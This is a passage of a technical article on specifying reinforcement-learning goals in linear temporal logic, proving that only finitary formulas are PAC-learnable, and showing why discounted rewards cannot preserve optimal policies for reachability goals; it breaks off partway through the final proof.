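# Translating linear temporal logic goals into discounted rewards, and the limits on learning them

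## Temporal goals, rewards and the meaning of "learnable"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. In the standard form, a designer assigns a numerical reward to each step, and the agent looks for behaviour that maximizes the accumulated reward. The designer can instead state the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), as a formula about the whole future of the system, such as "visit the charging station again and again" or "never enter the lab". The agent then looks for the behaviour most likely to make the formula true.

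Most well-understood learning algorithms work with rewards, so since the mid-2010s researchers have tried to translate temporal formulas into rewards. They have also tried to learn from the formulas directly. More recently, *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) proposed a benchmark that tests how well agents handle formulas and environments not seen in training.

### Environments, policies and runs

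The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A run is an infinite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state.

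As an example, take a robot in a small building with two rooms, a and b, and a corridor between them. From the corridor, the robot can go left to room a, go right to room b, or wait; from either room it can only return to the corridor. Each state has a label, the set of basic facts (atomic propositions) true there: {a} in room a, {b} in room b and the empty set in the corridor. Every run thus produces an infinite sequence of labels, and temporal formulas are statements about that sequence.

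In reinforcement learning, the agent knows the states, the actions and the initial state but not P (Chang and Bansal, 2026, *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*). It learns about P only by sampling from a simulator, which may be the real robot. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines two operations for the simulator. One resets the system to its initial state, and the other takes an action and draws the next state from the unknown distribution.

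### Linear temporal logic

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying computer programs, including concurrent programs that may run forever. Because a program that runs forever has no final answer to check, verifying it means checking that some properties always hold (two processes never use the same resource at once) and that some events eventually happen (a waiting process gets its turn).

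An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators. Its truth depends on an infinite sequence of labels w₀w₁w₂…, and the operators have these meanings:

- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true of the sequence that starts at w₁.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true of the sequence that starts at some position j, and φ is true of every sequence that starts before j.
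- F φ ("eventually") is short for "true U φ": φ holds from some position.
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ: there is no position at which φ fails.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, match three such formulas to classic control problems. Getting a car up a hill is F goal, which means that the car reaches the goal at some point. Balancing a pole on a cart is G safe, where "safe" means that the pole is up. Swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is FG upright, which means that from some moment on, the pendulum never falls.

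Swapping the two operators gives a weaker condition. GF upright allows the pendulum to fall any number of times, as long as it always comes up again. Formally, GF b is true if for every position i there is a position j ≥ i at which b holds, so b holds infinitely often. Goals of this form are recurrent goals, and common examples are patrolling, recharging and monitoring.

Operators can also be nested. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, express "visit the petrol station exactly once" as (¬p) U (p ∧ XG¬p), which means that no petrol stop happens until the first one, which must happen, and none happens from the next step on.

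A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under that policy makes the formula true. The best policy has the highest satisfaction probability, which may be below 1 because in some environments every policy has some chance of failing.

Reinforcement learning researchers turned to LTL because good rewards are hard to write. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that carries boxes. Its designer must decide when to give a reward, how heavily to weigh a collision against a delivery, and how much partial progress is worth. Each choice changes what the robot learns. In LTL, the task is one short formula, F g ∧ G¬o, where g stands for the target location and o for an obstacle. Alur and colleagues add that an engineer can check a finished policy against the formula independently of the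 training. The learner also has the formula from the start, whereas it discovers rewards only by exploring.

### What a finite prefix can settle

A learner sees only finite stretches of behaviour, so it matters how much a finite stretch can reveal about a formula. In 1987, Zohar Manna and Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into a hierarchy of seven classes, which Yang and colleagues use to separate the learnable formulas from the rest. Five of the classes matter here.

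| Class | Example | Can a finite prefix prove the example true? | Can a finite prefix prove it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | a ∧ X a | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee | F goal | Yes | No |
| Safety | G safe | No | Yes |
| Recurrence | GF b | No | No |
| Persistence | FG upright | No | No |

A formula is finitary if there is a fixed length H such that the first H labels always decide whether it holds. "Hold a for 100 steps" is finitary with H = 100. F goal is not finitary, because reaching the goal proves it true in finite time, but no finite number of steps without the goal proves it false. G safe is not finitary either, because one unsafe step proves it false, but no finite number of safe steps proves it true. Formulas that are not finitary are called infinite-horizon.

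No finite prefix can prove GF b true or false. After a million steps in which the robot entered room b every fourth step, the formula is true if the robot keeps returning to b forever and false if it never enters b again. The same is true after a million steps without a visit to b. A finite record can therefore make one policy look better than another, but the truth of GF b depends entirely on what happens after the record ends.

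### From a formula to an automaton

An agent needs a finite summary of its progress to work with an infinite-horizon formula, and a Büchi automaton provides one. It consists of a finite set of automaton states, a subset of accepting states, and a rule that gives the next automaton state from the current one and the current label. The automaton accepts a sequence of labels if the sequence makes it visit accepting states infinitely often.

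The goal "alternate between rooms a and b for ever", or GF a ∧ GF b, needs three automaton states:

- "Seek a" is the initial state. The automaton stays there until the label contains a, then moves to "seek b".
- "Seek b" works likewise: the automaton stays until the label contains b, then moves to "round done".
- "Round done" is the only accepting state. On the next label the automaton moves to "seek b" if the label contains a, and to "seek a" otherwise.

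The construction fails without the third state. If "seek b" were accepting, a robot that visited room a once and then waited in the corridor forever would pass. With the third state, infinitely many accepting visits mean infinitely many completed rounds. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes the general procedure, which takes several sets that a run must each visit infinitely often and reduces them to a single accepting set.

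This automaton is deterministic, meaning that from any state, each label leads to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula, and FG upright is the standard example. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the sequences in which the pendulum eventually stays up. After any finite number of falls, reading "upright" repeatedly would bring it to an accepting state, because it accepts every sequence that stays upright from some point on. We can therefore build a sequence that repeats "upright" until the automaton visits an accepting state, inserts one fall, and continues this way for ever. This sequence contains infinitely many falls and infinitely many accepting visits, so the automaton wrongly accepts it.

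The usual remedy is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may guess in an initial part and is deterministic afterwards. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that such automata are as expressive as general Büchi automata. For FG upright, the automaton stays in its initial part until it jumps to an accepting state, which it may do at any time. It remains in that state as long as the pendulum is up, and a fall sends it to a dead end. In practice the jump becomes an extra action for the agent, and taking it amounts to predicting that there will be no more falls. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, prefers these automata to the older deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton needs no guessing, but its acceptance condition also lists states that a run may visit only finitely often, which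 is hard to turn into a reward.

### The product of environment and automaton

The product MDP runs the automaton in step with the environment. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. An action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads the label of s, and with probability 0 otherwise. The agent can simulate the product without knowing P by taking a step in the environment, reading the label and updating the automaton.

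In the building, the product has at most 3 × 3 = 9 states. Without the product, a memoryless policy that always makes the same choice in the corridor reaches at most one of the two rooms. A policy that tosses a coin there visits both infinitely often with probability 1, but it makes unnecessary trips. The product contains several versions of the corridor, so a memoryless policy can go right in (corridor, seek b) and left in the others. The robot then cycles through four product states: (corridor, round done), (room a, seek a), (corridor, seek b) and (room b, seek b).

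Shao proves the general result behind the example, that the highest probability of satisfying the goal in the environment equals the highest probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often in the product. A memoryless policy that is best in the product becomes a finite-memory policy in the environment, with the automaton's state as its memory.

### End components

The parts of the product that a run can occupy forever are called end components. An end component is a set of state–action pairs that is closed, meaning that none of its actions can lead outside it, and strongly connected, meaning that the agent can get from any of its states to any other using only its actions. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. The four-state cycle above, with the action the robot takes in each state, is an example.

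Under any policy, the state-action pairs that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often, and this action leads to s′ with probability 0.01, the chance of missing s′ a thousand times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the chance of missing it forever from some point on is zero. So the run also returns to s′ infinitely often, which makes the set closed. The set is connected because the run keeps travelling between all its states. Therefore, with probability 1, the run satisfies the goal exactly when the end component it settles in is accepting.

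"Settles in" must mean that the run keeps using all of the component. Staying inside a large accepting component is not enough, because it may contain smaller, non-accepting ones. If the robot waits forever in (corridor, seek b), it never leaves the region that contains the good cycle, but it never completes another round. Le and colleagues met this difficulty when they designed rewards for staying in accepting components.

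Satisfying an LTL goal thus reduces to reachability, because the agent must reach an accepting end component, then stay in it and satisfy the acceptance condition. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) treats reachability as the core problem for this reason. In one of Shao's test environments, a random gate sends the agent towards either a region where it can meet the goal for ever or one where it cannot. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the goal there is the probability that the gate sends the agent towards the first region.

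Whether a set is an end component depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. A transition that leaves the set with probability one in a billion can stop it from being an end component, just as one with probability one half can. An agent that learns from samples has great trouble telling a probability of one in a billion from zero.

### Two ways of adding up rewards

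On the reward side, write rₜ for the reward at step t. The discounted return of a run is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected discounted return of its runs. The limit-average reward is the long-run reward per step:

lim inf (as t → ∞) of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t].

The lower limit (lim inf) is there because the averages may go up and down for ever without converging.

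A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express some simple tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going to a place t and then back to the start. On the path between them, the right reward depends on whether the agent has already reached t, and the state does not record that. A reward machine adds this memory. It consists of a finite set U of machine states, an initial machine state u₀, a rule that updates the machine state after each step, and a rule that sets the reward from the machine state and the step.

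A reward machine resembles a Büchi automaton, but it outputs numerical rewards and has no acceptance condition. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) compares reward machines and logical formulas to two styles of programming. The designer specifies how to give rewards when using a reward machine, and what to reward when using a formula.

For the building, a machine with two states, "heading for a" and "heading for b", can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot enters room b while heading there. Starting from the corridor, the alternating robot receives this reward at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 0.9² / (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.36, and its limit-average reward is 1/4. If the robot waits 100 steps before it sets off, the limit average is still 1/4 and GF a ∧ GF b is still true, but the discounted return is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰⁰, which reduces it to about 0.00006.

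### What counts as learning, and the two questions

The usual standard for learning from a finite number of samples is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let V(π) be the satisfaction probability of policy π, and V* the highest possible value. A formula is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, for every environment, every error ε > 0 and every failure rate δ > 0, returns a policy π with

Pr[V(π) ≥ V* − ε] ≥ 1 − δ

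after a number of samples N that depends only on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, then ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 mean that at least 99 training runs in 100, on average, must yield a policy that succeeds with probability 0.85 or more.

N may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them and so could not tell when it had sampled enough. Definitions differ in other respects. Yang and colleagues require N to be polynomial in the sizes and in 1/ε and 1/δ. Alur and colleagues allow any function, and use N to bound the number of times that an algorithm, running forever, outputs a policy whose value is more than ε below the best. Allowing any function makes the standard easier to meet, so a proof that no algorithm meets it is a stronger result. A weaker standard, convergence in the limit, requires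 only that the policies' values approach the best value with probability 1, with no bound on how long this takes.

Discounted rewards are efficiently PAC-learnable. This is the main reason to turn a formula into a discounted reward, and it raises two questions.

Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving translation to formalize what it means to rewrite the goal as a reward. The designer knows the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities P, and must produce a reward such that, for every possible P, each policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula. Some researchers instead change the goal by discounting the temporal operators.

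Yang and colleagues proved that, under the PAC standard, an agent can learn a goal from samples if and only if the goal's formula is finitary. This holds whether or not the goal is first translated into a reward.

Knowing whether a goal can be translated into a discounted reward does not settle whether it can be learned, or vice versa. Even a perfect translation only guarantees that the optimal policies for the reward are also optimal for the formula. A PAC algorithm returns near-optimal policies, and a policy that is near-optimal for the reward might still be poor for the formula. If no translation exists, an agent may still be able to learn the goal without using a discounted reward.

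## Why no fixed number of samples is enough

The proof that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary uses two very small environments. Researchers had already noticed that agents learn infinite-horizon goals slowly, and in 2017 Michael Littman and co-authors described an environment in which one such goal is intractable. Yang and colleagues turned these observations into a proof that covers every infinite-horizon formula.

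### Two mirror-image environments

Both environments have a start state g, a goal state h and a trap q. The agent has two actions, a₁ and a₂. Once it enters h or q, it stays there for ever. In g, each action usually does nothing, but with a small probability p it moves the agent:

| Environment | Action a₁ in g | Action a₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | to h with probability p | to q with probability p |
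| M₂ | to q with probability p | to h with probability p |

The agent is like a person facing two unmarked buttons. One opens the door to the goal and the other opens a trapdoor, but nearly every press of either button does nothing.

The goal is F h. In M₁ the best policy always takes a₁. The chance that the agent is still in g after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so this policy reaches h with probability 1. This holds for any p > 0, even one in a billion, because F h sets no deadline. A policy that always takes a₂ in M₁ reaches h with probability 0. Confusing the two environments can therefore reduce the agent's probability of reaching h from 1 to 0.

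The agent can tell which environment it is in only by seeing an exit from g, and one exit is enough. Until then, no number of presses helps it tell the environments apart, because both actions fail with probability 1 − p in both environments.

### The lower bound, step by step

Let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the probabilities that policy π reaches h in M₁ and in M₂. The argument has four steps.

1. Every policy satisfies V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1. A run leaves g with probability 1, and the chance of leaving at any given step does not depend on the action or the environment. If the last action before the exit is a₁, the run ends in h in M₁ and in q in M₂. If it is a₂, the run ends in q in M₁ and in h in M₂.
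2. For ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both environments. The best value is 1 in each, so such a policy would need V₁ and V₂ both above 1/2, and their sum would exceed 1.
3. A learner that has seen no exit fails with probability at least 1/2 in one of the environments. Its data have the same distribution in both, so the probability that it returns a good policy for M₁ and the probability that it returns a good policy for M₂ add up to at most 1.
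4. N samples contain no exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, since each sample from g produces an exit with probability p.

Together, steps 3 and 4 mean that in one of the two environments the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. The PAC standard allows a failure probability of at most δ, so

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ.

Multiplying by 2, taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the bound of Yang and colleagues:

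N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 the numerator is log 0.2, or about −1.609, and the bound takes these values:

| p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 1.6/p. The bound is also exact for this pair of environments. Suppose a learner takes N samples of g, picks the right action if it sees an exit, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose which action to take forever. It fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)ᴺ, so the number of samples in the table is enough for it.

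The bound contradicts PAC-learnability because shrinking p changes none of the quantities that N may depend on. For example, someone might claim that an algorithm needs only a million samples for three states, two actions and ε = δ = 0.1. If p is one in ten million, the chance of seeing no exit in a million samples is about 0.90, so the algorithm fails in one of the environments with probability at least 0.45. A billion samples would also be too few for a smaller p, and so would any number given by a function of the permitted quantities, polynomial or not.

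### Why a better simulator does not help

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent must reach a distant state before it can try an action there, and getting there may take many attempts. In an easier setting, called planning with a generative model, the agent has a simulator that it can query to see what happens if it takes action a in any state s, without first going to s.

Yang and colleagues proved the impossibility for this stronger learner, which can query any state, and the result for ordinary agents follows as a special case. Querying g directly saves the time needed to reach it, but the learner still has to sample from g until a rare transition occurs. Only samples from g are informative, and the bound already allows the learner to take all N of its samples there.

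### From F h to every infinite-horizon formula

So far the argument covers one formula. To extend it, Yang and colleagues look for label sequences on which a formula never commits itself. Take an infinite sequence that begins with a finite word u and then repeats a finite word v for ever, where a word is a sequence of labels. Suppose that the formula φ is true of this sequence. The sequence is uncommittable if there are finite words x and y such that φ is false of

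u, then v repeated i times, then x, then y repeated for ever

for every i = 0, 1, 2, and so on. However long the pattern v has lasted, the same continuation reverses the verdict. A sequence of which φ is false is uncommittable if some such continuation always makes φ true.

| Formula | True sequence that can always turn false | False sequence that can always turn true |
|---|---|---|
| a ∧ X a | None | None |
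| F h | None | Never h; then h |
| G safe | Always safe; then one unsafe step | None |
| GF b | b at every step; then never b again | Never b; then b at every step |
| FG upright | Always upright; then down for ever | Always down; then upright for ever |

Finitary formulas have no uncommittable sequences. If the first H labels determine whether the formula holds, no continuation can change the result once v has repeated enough times to fill those H places.

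Every infinite-horizon formula has at least one. A formula in both the guarantee and safety classes is finitary, so an infinite-horizon formula lies outside at least one of them.

Suppose that φ is not a guarantee formula, and take a deterministic Rabin automaton for it. A cycle is accepting if repeating it forever makes φ true, and rejecting if repeating it forever makes φ false. The automaton must contain a path from a reachable accepting cycle to a rejecting one. Otherwise, entering an accepting cycle would be finite proof that φ holds, and φ would be a guarantee formula. (If no run can reach an accepting cycle, φ is always false and therefore finitary.) The labels on the way to the accepting cycle give u, the labels around it give v, the connecting path gives x, and the rejecting cycle gives y. For a formula outside the safety class, the argument is the same with accepting and rejecting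 cycles exchanged.

Yang and colleagues then use the words u, v, x and y to build two environments. They replace the single state g with a chain of states whose labels spell u and then v. At the end of the chain, either action returns the agent to the start of v with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one action leads to a region h and the other to a region q. The two environments differ only in which action leads to which region.

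If the uncommittable sequence is true, region h repeats v forever, while region q produces x and then repeats y. If it is false, the two regions swap outputs. In either case, with probability 1, a run satisfies φ exactly when it enters region h. Any policy therefore has the same probability of satisfying φ as of reaching h, so the bound for F h also applies to φ. The formula fixes the number of states, so p can again shrink without changing anything that N may depend on.

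### The bound for GF b

Three states are enough for the recurrent goal GF b. We pair the sequence in which b holds at every step with the continuation in which b never holds again. State g then has the label {b}, the goal region is a single state h with the label {b}, and the trap is a single state q with the empty label.

A run could also satisfy GF b by staying in g forever, but that has probability 0 because every action in g leaves g with probability p. So the run ends in h, where b holds forever, or in q, where b never holds again. The policy "always a₁" satisfies GF b with probability 1 in M₁ and probability 0 in M₂.

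Suppose p is one in a million and the learner takes 1,000 samples from g. With probability 0.999 it sees no exit, and b holds in every state it has seen. Both actions then score perfectly on any measure of how often the agent visits b, but one of them leads to certain failure. To be right with probability 0.9, the learner needs about 1.6 million samples, the same number as for F h.

The chain of states matters for goals with more structure. One example is "alternate between rooms a and b for ever" in the building with two rooms and a corridor, where v is a full round (room a, corridor, room b, corridor) and the continuation is to stay in the corridor. At the end of each round, the robot chooses between two actions that nearly always start the next round. Once in a million rounds, one action strands the robot in the corridor for good, and the other puts it on a track where it patrols for ever.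 The robot can complete many thousands of perfect rounds without learning which action strands it.

GF b has uncommittable sequences of both kinds, whereas F h and G safe have one kind each. Having both kinds doesn't give a larger bound, because the proof needs only one such sequence. As far as this argument shows, an agent that must keep returning to b forever faces the same obstacle as one that must reach h once.

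### Why finitary formulas are learnable

Adding a deadline to the goal removes the obstacle. Suppose the two mirror-image environments stay the same, but the goal F h becomes "reach h within 100 steps", which is finitary. The best policy now reaches h in time with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.0001 when p is one in a million. Every policy is then within ε = 0.1 of the best, so any policy the learner returns is good enough.

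The choice of action matters only if 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ is above 0.1, which requires p to be above about 0.00105. For any such p, a learner that takes 1,528 samples from g and tosses a coin if no exit appears fails with probability at most 0.1. So 1,528 samples are enough in this pair of environments for every value of p, and the learner does not need to know p.

For the general proof, Yang and colleagues turn the formula into a reward problem with a fixed end:

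1. They compile the finitary formula into a finite automaton that decides it within H steps.
2. They run the automaton in step with the environment, as in the product MDP, and pay a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters its accepting state and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward, with no discounting, equals the satisfaction probability.
3. They apply an existing algorithm, ORLC, which Christoph Dann and co-authors published in 2019 for rewards over a fixed number of steps.

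Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that ORLC needs grows no faster than

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

where |S| is the number of states in the product and |A| the number of actions. No transition probability appears in this expression. The cost lies elsewhere. Doubling the horizon multiplies the first term by 8 and the second by 16, and in the worst case the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Being PAC-learnable does not make a finitary goal cheap to learn.

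### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also checked whether existing algorithms for LTL goals depend on p in practice. They combined five published ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning algorithms (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA). They ran all 15 combinations on F h in the mirror-image environment and on F goal in a grid world with traps, where the agent sometimes fails to move.

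In the mirror-image environment, the researchers tested five values of p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, with 21 sample sizes, from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 settings, they estimated the algorithm's success rate, which is how often it returned a policy within ε = 0.1 of the best, by repeating the training until the standard deviation of the estimate was at most 0.01. For every p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, and smaller values of p shifted the curve toward larger sample sizes. The researchers then recorded how many samples each p required for a success rate of 0.9.

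They describe the growth of this number as exponential. Each value of p in the experiment is the previous one divided by √10, or about 3.16, so a number that grows by a constant factor from one value to the next is exponential in the number of steps but only a power of 1/p. The lower bound also grows this way. For a success rate of 0.9, or δ = 0.1, it gives 16, 51, 161, 509 and 1,609 samples at the five values of p, a factor of about 3.16 each time.

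The difficulty of learning this environment is better described as proportional to 1/p than as exponential in 1/p. An exponential curve through 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 161 at p = 0.01 would pass a trillion at p = 0.001. The algorithms needed far fewer, since all of them converged within 100,000 steps with the learning rates and exploration settings the team had chosen.

The slower growth does not weaken the theorem, which requires only that the number of samples grow without limit as p approaches 0. The experiment gives the theorem limited support. All the algorithms eventually succeeded, but the time they took depended on p, which a learner does not know. Both test formulas require the agent to reach a state only once, so only the proof supports the theorem for recurrent goals.

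### A separate result for safety goals

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved a narrower theorem, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety goals. Their environments have two rooms and an unsafe state. The agent starts in the first room, where it can stay or move permanently to the second. One room is completely safe. In the other, each step leads to the unsafe state with a small probability η. The goal is G safe, and the agent does not know which room is the safe one.

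If the second room leaks, a policy within ε of the best must stay in the first room forever with probability at least 1 − ε. If the first room leaks, that same policy ends in the unsafe state with probability at least 1 − ε. So for ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both cases.

The rest of the proof uses their version of the PAC standard. The algorithm outputs one policy per step, and the standard limits how many of these can be bad. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with probability 0.9, to output at most 1,000 bad policies. Consider its first 2,001 outputs, and let η be 1 in 20,000. With probability at least 0.9, no leak occurs in the first 2,001 samples, so the algorithm has the same data as it would in a building without leaks.

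If the promise held, then in the building without leaks, there would be a probability of at least 0.8 that most of the 2,001 policies are good for "the second room leaks", and also a probability of at least 0.8 that most are good for "the first room leaks". Each policy is good for at most one of the two cases, so the two majorities cannot occur together, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The promise is therefore false, and a larger promise fails for a smaller η.

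This proof shows that one particular safety goal is not learnable, whereas Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample for each infinite-horizon formula and so establish exactly which formulas are learnable. Alur and colleagues add that their proof is easy to adapt to reachability. Because a limit-average reward can express a safety goal, they conclude that limit-average rewards are not PAC-learnable in general either. They trace the problem to a lack of robustness, because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can turn the best policy into the worst.

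### Which objectives are learnable

LTL formulas and discounted rewards are both examples of an objective, a rule that assigns a number to every infinite run. A formula assigns 1 to runs that satisfy it and 0 to the rest. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, gave a condition under which any objective is learnable. An objective f is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that

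|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ ε for all runs w and w′ that agree on their first H steps.

In other words, what happens after step H can change the result by at most ε. The team proved that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable when the number of samples can be any function of ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, not just a polynomial.

The proof cuts each run off at step H. The learner extends the first H steps into an infinite run in some fixed way, for instance by repeating one state and action forever, and assigns the objective's value for that run as a single reward at step H. This changes the value of any policy by at most the chosen tolerance. The result is a reward problem with a fixed end, which ORLC can solve. If the tolerance is ε/3, the cut adds an error of at most ε/3 for the learned policy and ε/3 for the best policy. Learning adds at most another ε/3, so the total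 error is at most ε.

Because the reward at step H may depend on the whole history, the construction treats every possible history as a separate state. With three states and two actions, there are 6ᴴ histories of length H, or more than 60 million when H = 10. The theorem shows that some number of samples is enough, but the number this construction gives is far too large to use.

Discounted rewards meet the condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps adds at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the return. For γ = 0.9, 66 steps are enough to bring this below ε = 0.01. With a discounted reward for reaching h, choosing the wrong policy in the hard cases of the mirror-image environments loses very little reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on entering h, with γ = 0.99 and p = one in a million. The best policy then has an expected return of about 0.0001 and the worst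 has 0, so any policy is near-optimal for the reward.

An LTL formula meets the condition exactly when it is finitary. Its value is always 0 or 1, so for ε below 1, two runs that agree on their first H steps must have the same value, which is the definition of finitary. GF b fails the condition because no finite prefix determines whether it is true or false. Limit-average rewards also fail, because the long-run average does not depend on any finite beginning.

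*On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) illustrates the boundary between learnable and unlearnable goals with a robot on a slippery grid. "Reach the goal without stepping on water" is an infinite-horizon goal, and no algorithm can PAC-learn it. With a limit of 15 steps, it becomes finitary and learnable. A third version draws the time limit at random from a geometric distribution with a mean of 15 steps. This version is not an LTL formula, but it is uniformly continuous, because the limit exceeds H steps with probability (14/15)ᴴ. H = 67 is enough to bring this probability below ε = 0.01.

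The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The 2023 paper gives a counterexample, an objective that assigns 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which each run of a's is one longer than the last, and 1 to every other sequence. The objective is not continuous, since a sequence can follow this pattern for arbitrarily many steps and then depart from it. It is still easy to learn, because in a finite environment a memoryless policy produces exactly this sequence with probability 0, so the learner can return any memoryless policy without taking a sample. Yang and colleagues knew of no objective in the literature that behaves like this.

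A second theorem in the same paper covers computable objectives, meaning those whose value a program can approximate to any accuracy by reading enough of the run. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, and a program can calculate the horizon H, so a learner can carry out the whole construction. The team used this theorem to prove that three existing objectives are learnable: discounted reward machines, a scheme with different discount factors at accepting and other states, and a version of LTL whose operators expire at random. This is consistent with the result for LTL because each of these objectives, with its parameters fixed, is a different goal from the original formula.

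### What the theorem does not rule out

An agent may still learn an infinite-horizon goal well in a particular environment, as the algorithms in the experiment did. But no number of samples, fixed in advance for all environments, is enough to guarantee a near-optimal policy with the required probability. The theorem does not rule out convergence in the limit.

Knowledge about the environment can also restore the guarantee. If p is known to be at least 0.01 in the mirror-image pair, 161 samples are enough for δ = 0.1, and there are algorithms that use such a minimum probability in general. Yang and colleagues point to a method for guarantee formulas that doesn't need this knowledge. It runs for a given time and returns a policy with a valid error bound, but the bound may be 1, in which case the policy could be as bad as possible.

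The proof applies only when ε and δ are both below 1/2. If δ is 1/2 or more, a coin toss between "always a₁" and "always a₂" meets the standard in the mirror-image pair without any samples. If ε is 1/2 or more, so does the policy that chooses at random at every step, since it reaches h with probability 1/2 in both environments. PAC-learnability requires success for all positive values of ε and δ, so these exceptions do not make any formula PAC-learnable. However, the theorem does not settle whether a learner could always get within, say, 0.6 of the best.

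Finally, the designer can change the goal. "Visit b at least once in every 100 steps, for the next 10,000 steps" is finitary and therefore learnable, and it may be enough for many robots. But a policy that meets this goal may never visit b again after step 10,000. With a deadline, a learner can also ignore rare events and still find a near-optimal policy. In the mirror-image environments with p = one in a million, for example, "always a₂" is near-optimal in M₁ for reaching h within 100 steps, even though it never reaches h.

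## Why a discounted reward cannot stand in for reaching a state

A designer can keep the goal unchanged and look for a discounted reward with the same best policies. This fails even for the simplest infinite-horizon goal, F b, which requires the agent to reach b at some point.

### An example with a ferry

Suppose a robot must cross a river to reach b. It has two options:

- Jump. With probability 0.9 the robot lands in b at once. Otherwise it falls into the river and never gets out.
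- Wait for the ferry. At each step, the ferry comes with probability 0.001 and takes the robot to b.

The ferry takes 1,000 steps to arrive on average, but it eventually arrives with probability 1. Jumping succeeds with probability 0.9, so waiting is the best policy for F b.

Now replace the formula with a reward of 1 on arrival in b. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, a run that first reaches the target at step k then has a return of γᵏ. For γ = 0.99, the two policies have these values:

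- Jumping: 0.9γ = 0.891
- Waiting: 0.001γ + 0.001 · 0.999γ² + … = 0.001γ / (1 − 0.999γ), or about 0.090

An agent that maximizes this reward jumps. A larger reward on arrival does not change this choice, because it multiplies both values by the same number. A reward of 1 for every step spent in b does not change it either, because it multiplies both values by 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

Waiting has the higher value only if 0.001 / (1 − 0.999γ) is above 0.9, which requires γ to be above about 0.99989.

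### What a translation has to achieve

A cleverer reward might still work. To count as an optimality-preserving translation of a formula φ, the new objective φ′ must satisfy, for every choice of the transition probabilities P,

Opt(P, φ′) ⊆ Opt(P, φ),

where Opt(P, φ) is the set of policies that are best for φ when the probabilities are P.

The inclusion is required in only one direction, so the reward may rank some of the goal's best policies above others. For example, if several policies reach b with probability 1, the fastest may earn the highest reward. The designer may also build a different reward machine for each set of states and labels, and choose any γ below 1, using anything except P.

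Alur and colleagues prove that the translation is impossible even with this freedom. Their Theorem 1 gives a set of states, actions and labels for which every discounted reward machine fails for some P.

### The proof

The river example has the same structure as the environment in their proof. Let the jump succeed with probability p, and let the ferry come with probability q at each step. Suppose some reward machine with discount factor γ works for every p and q. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change which policies are best, so we can assume all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

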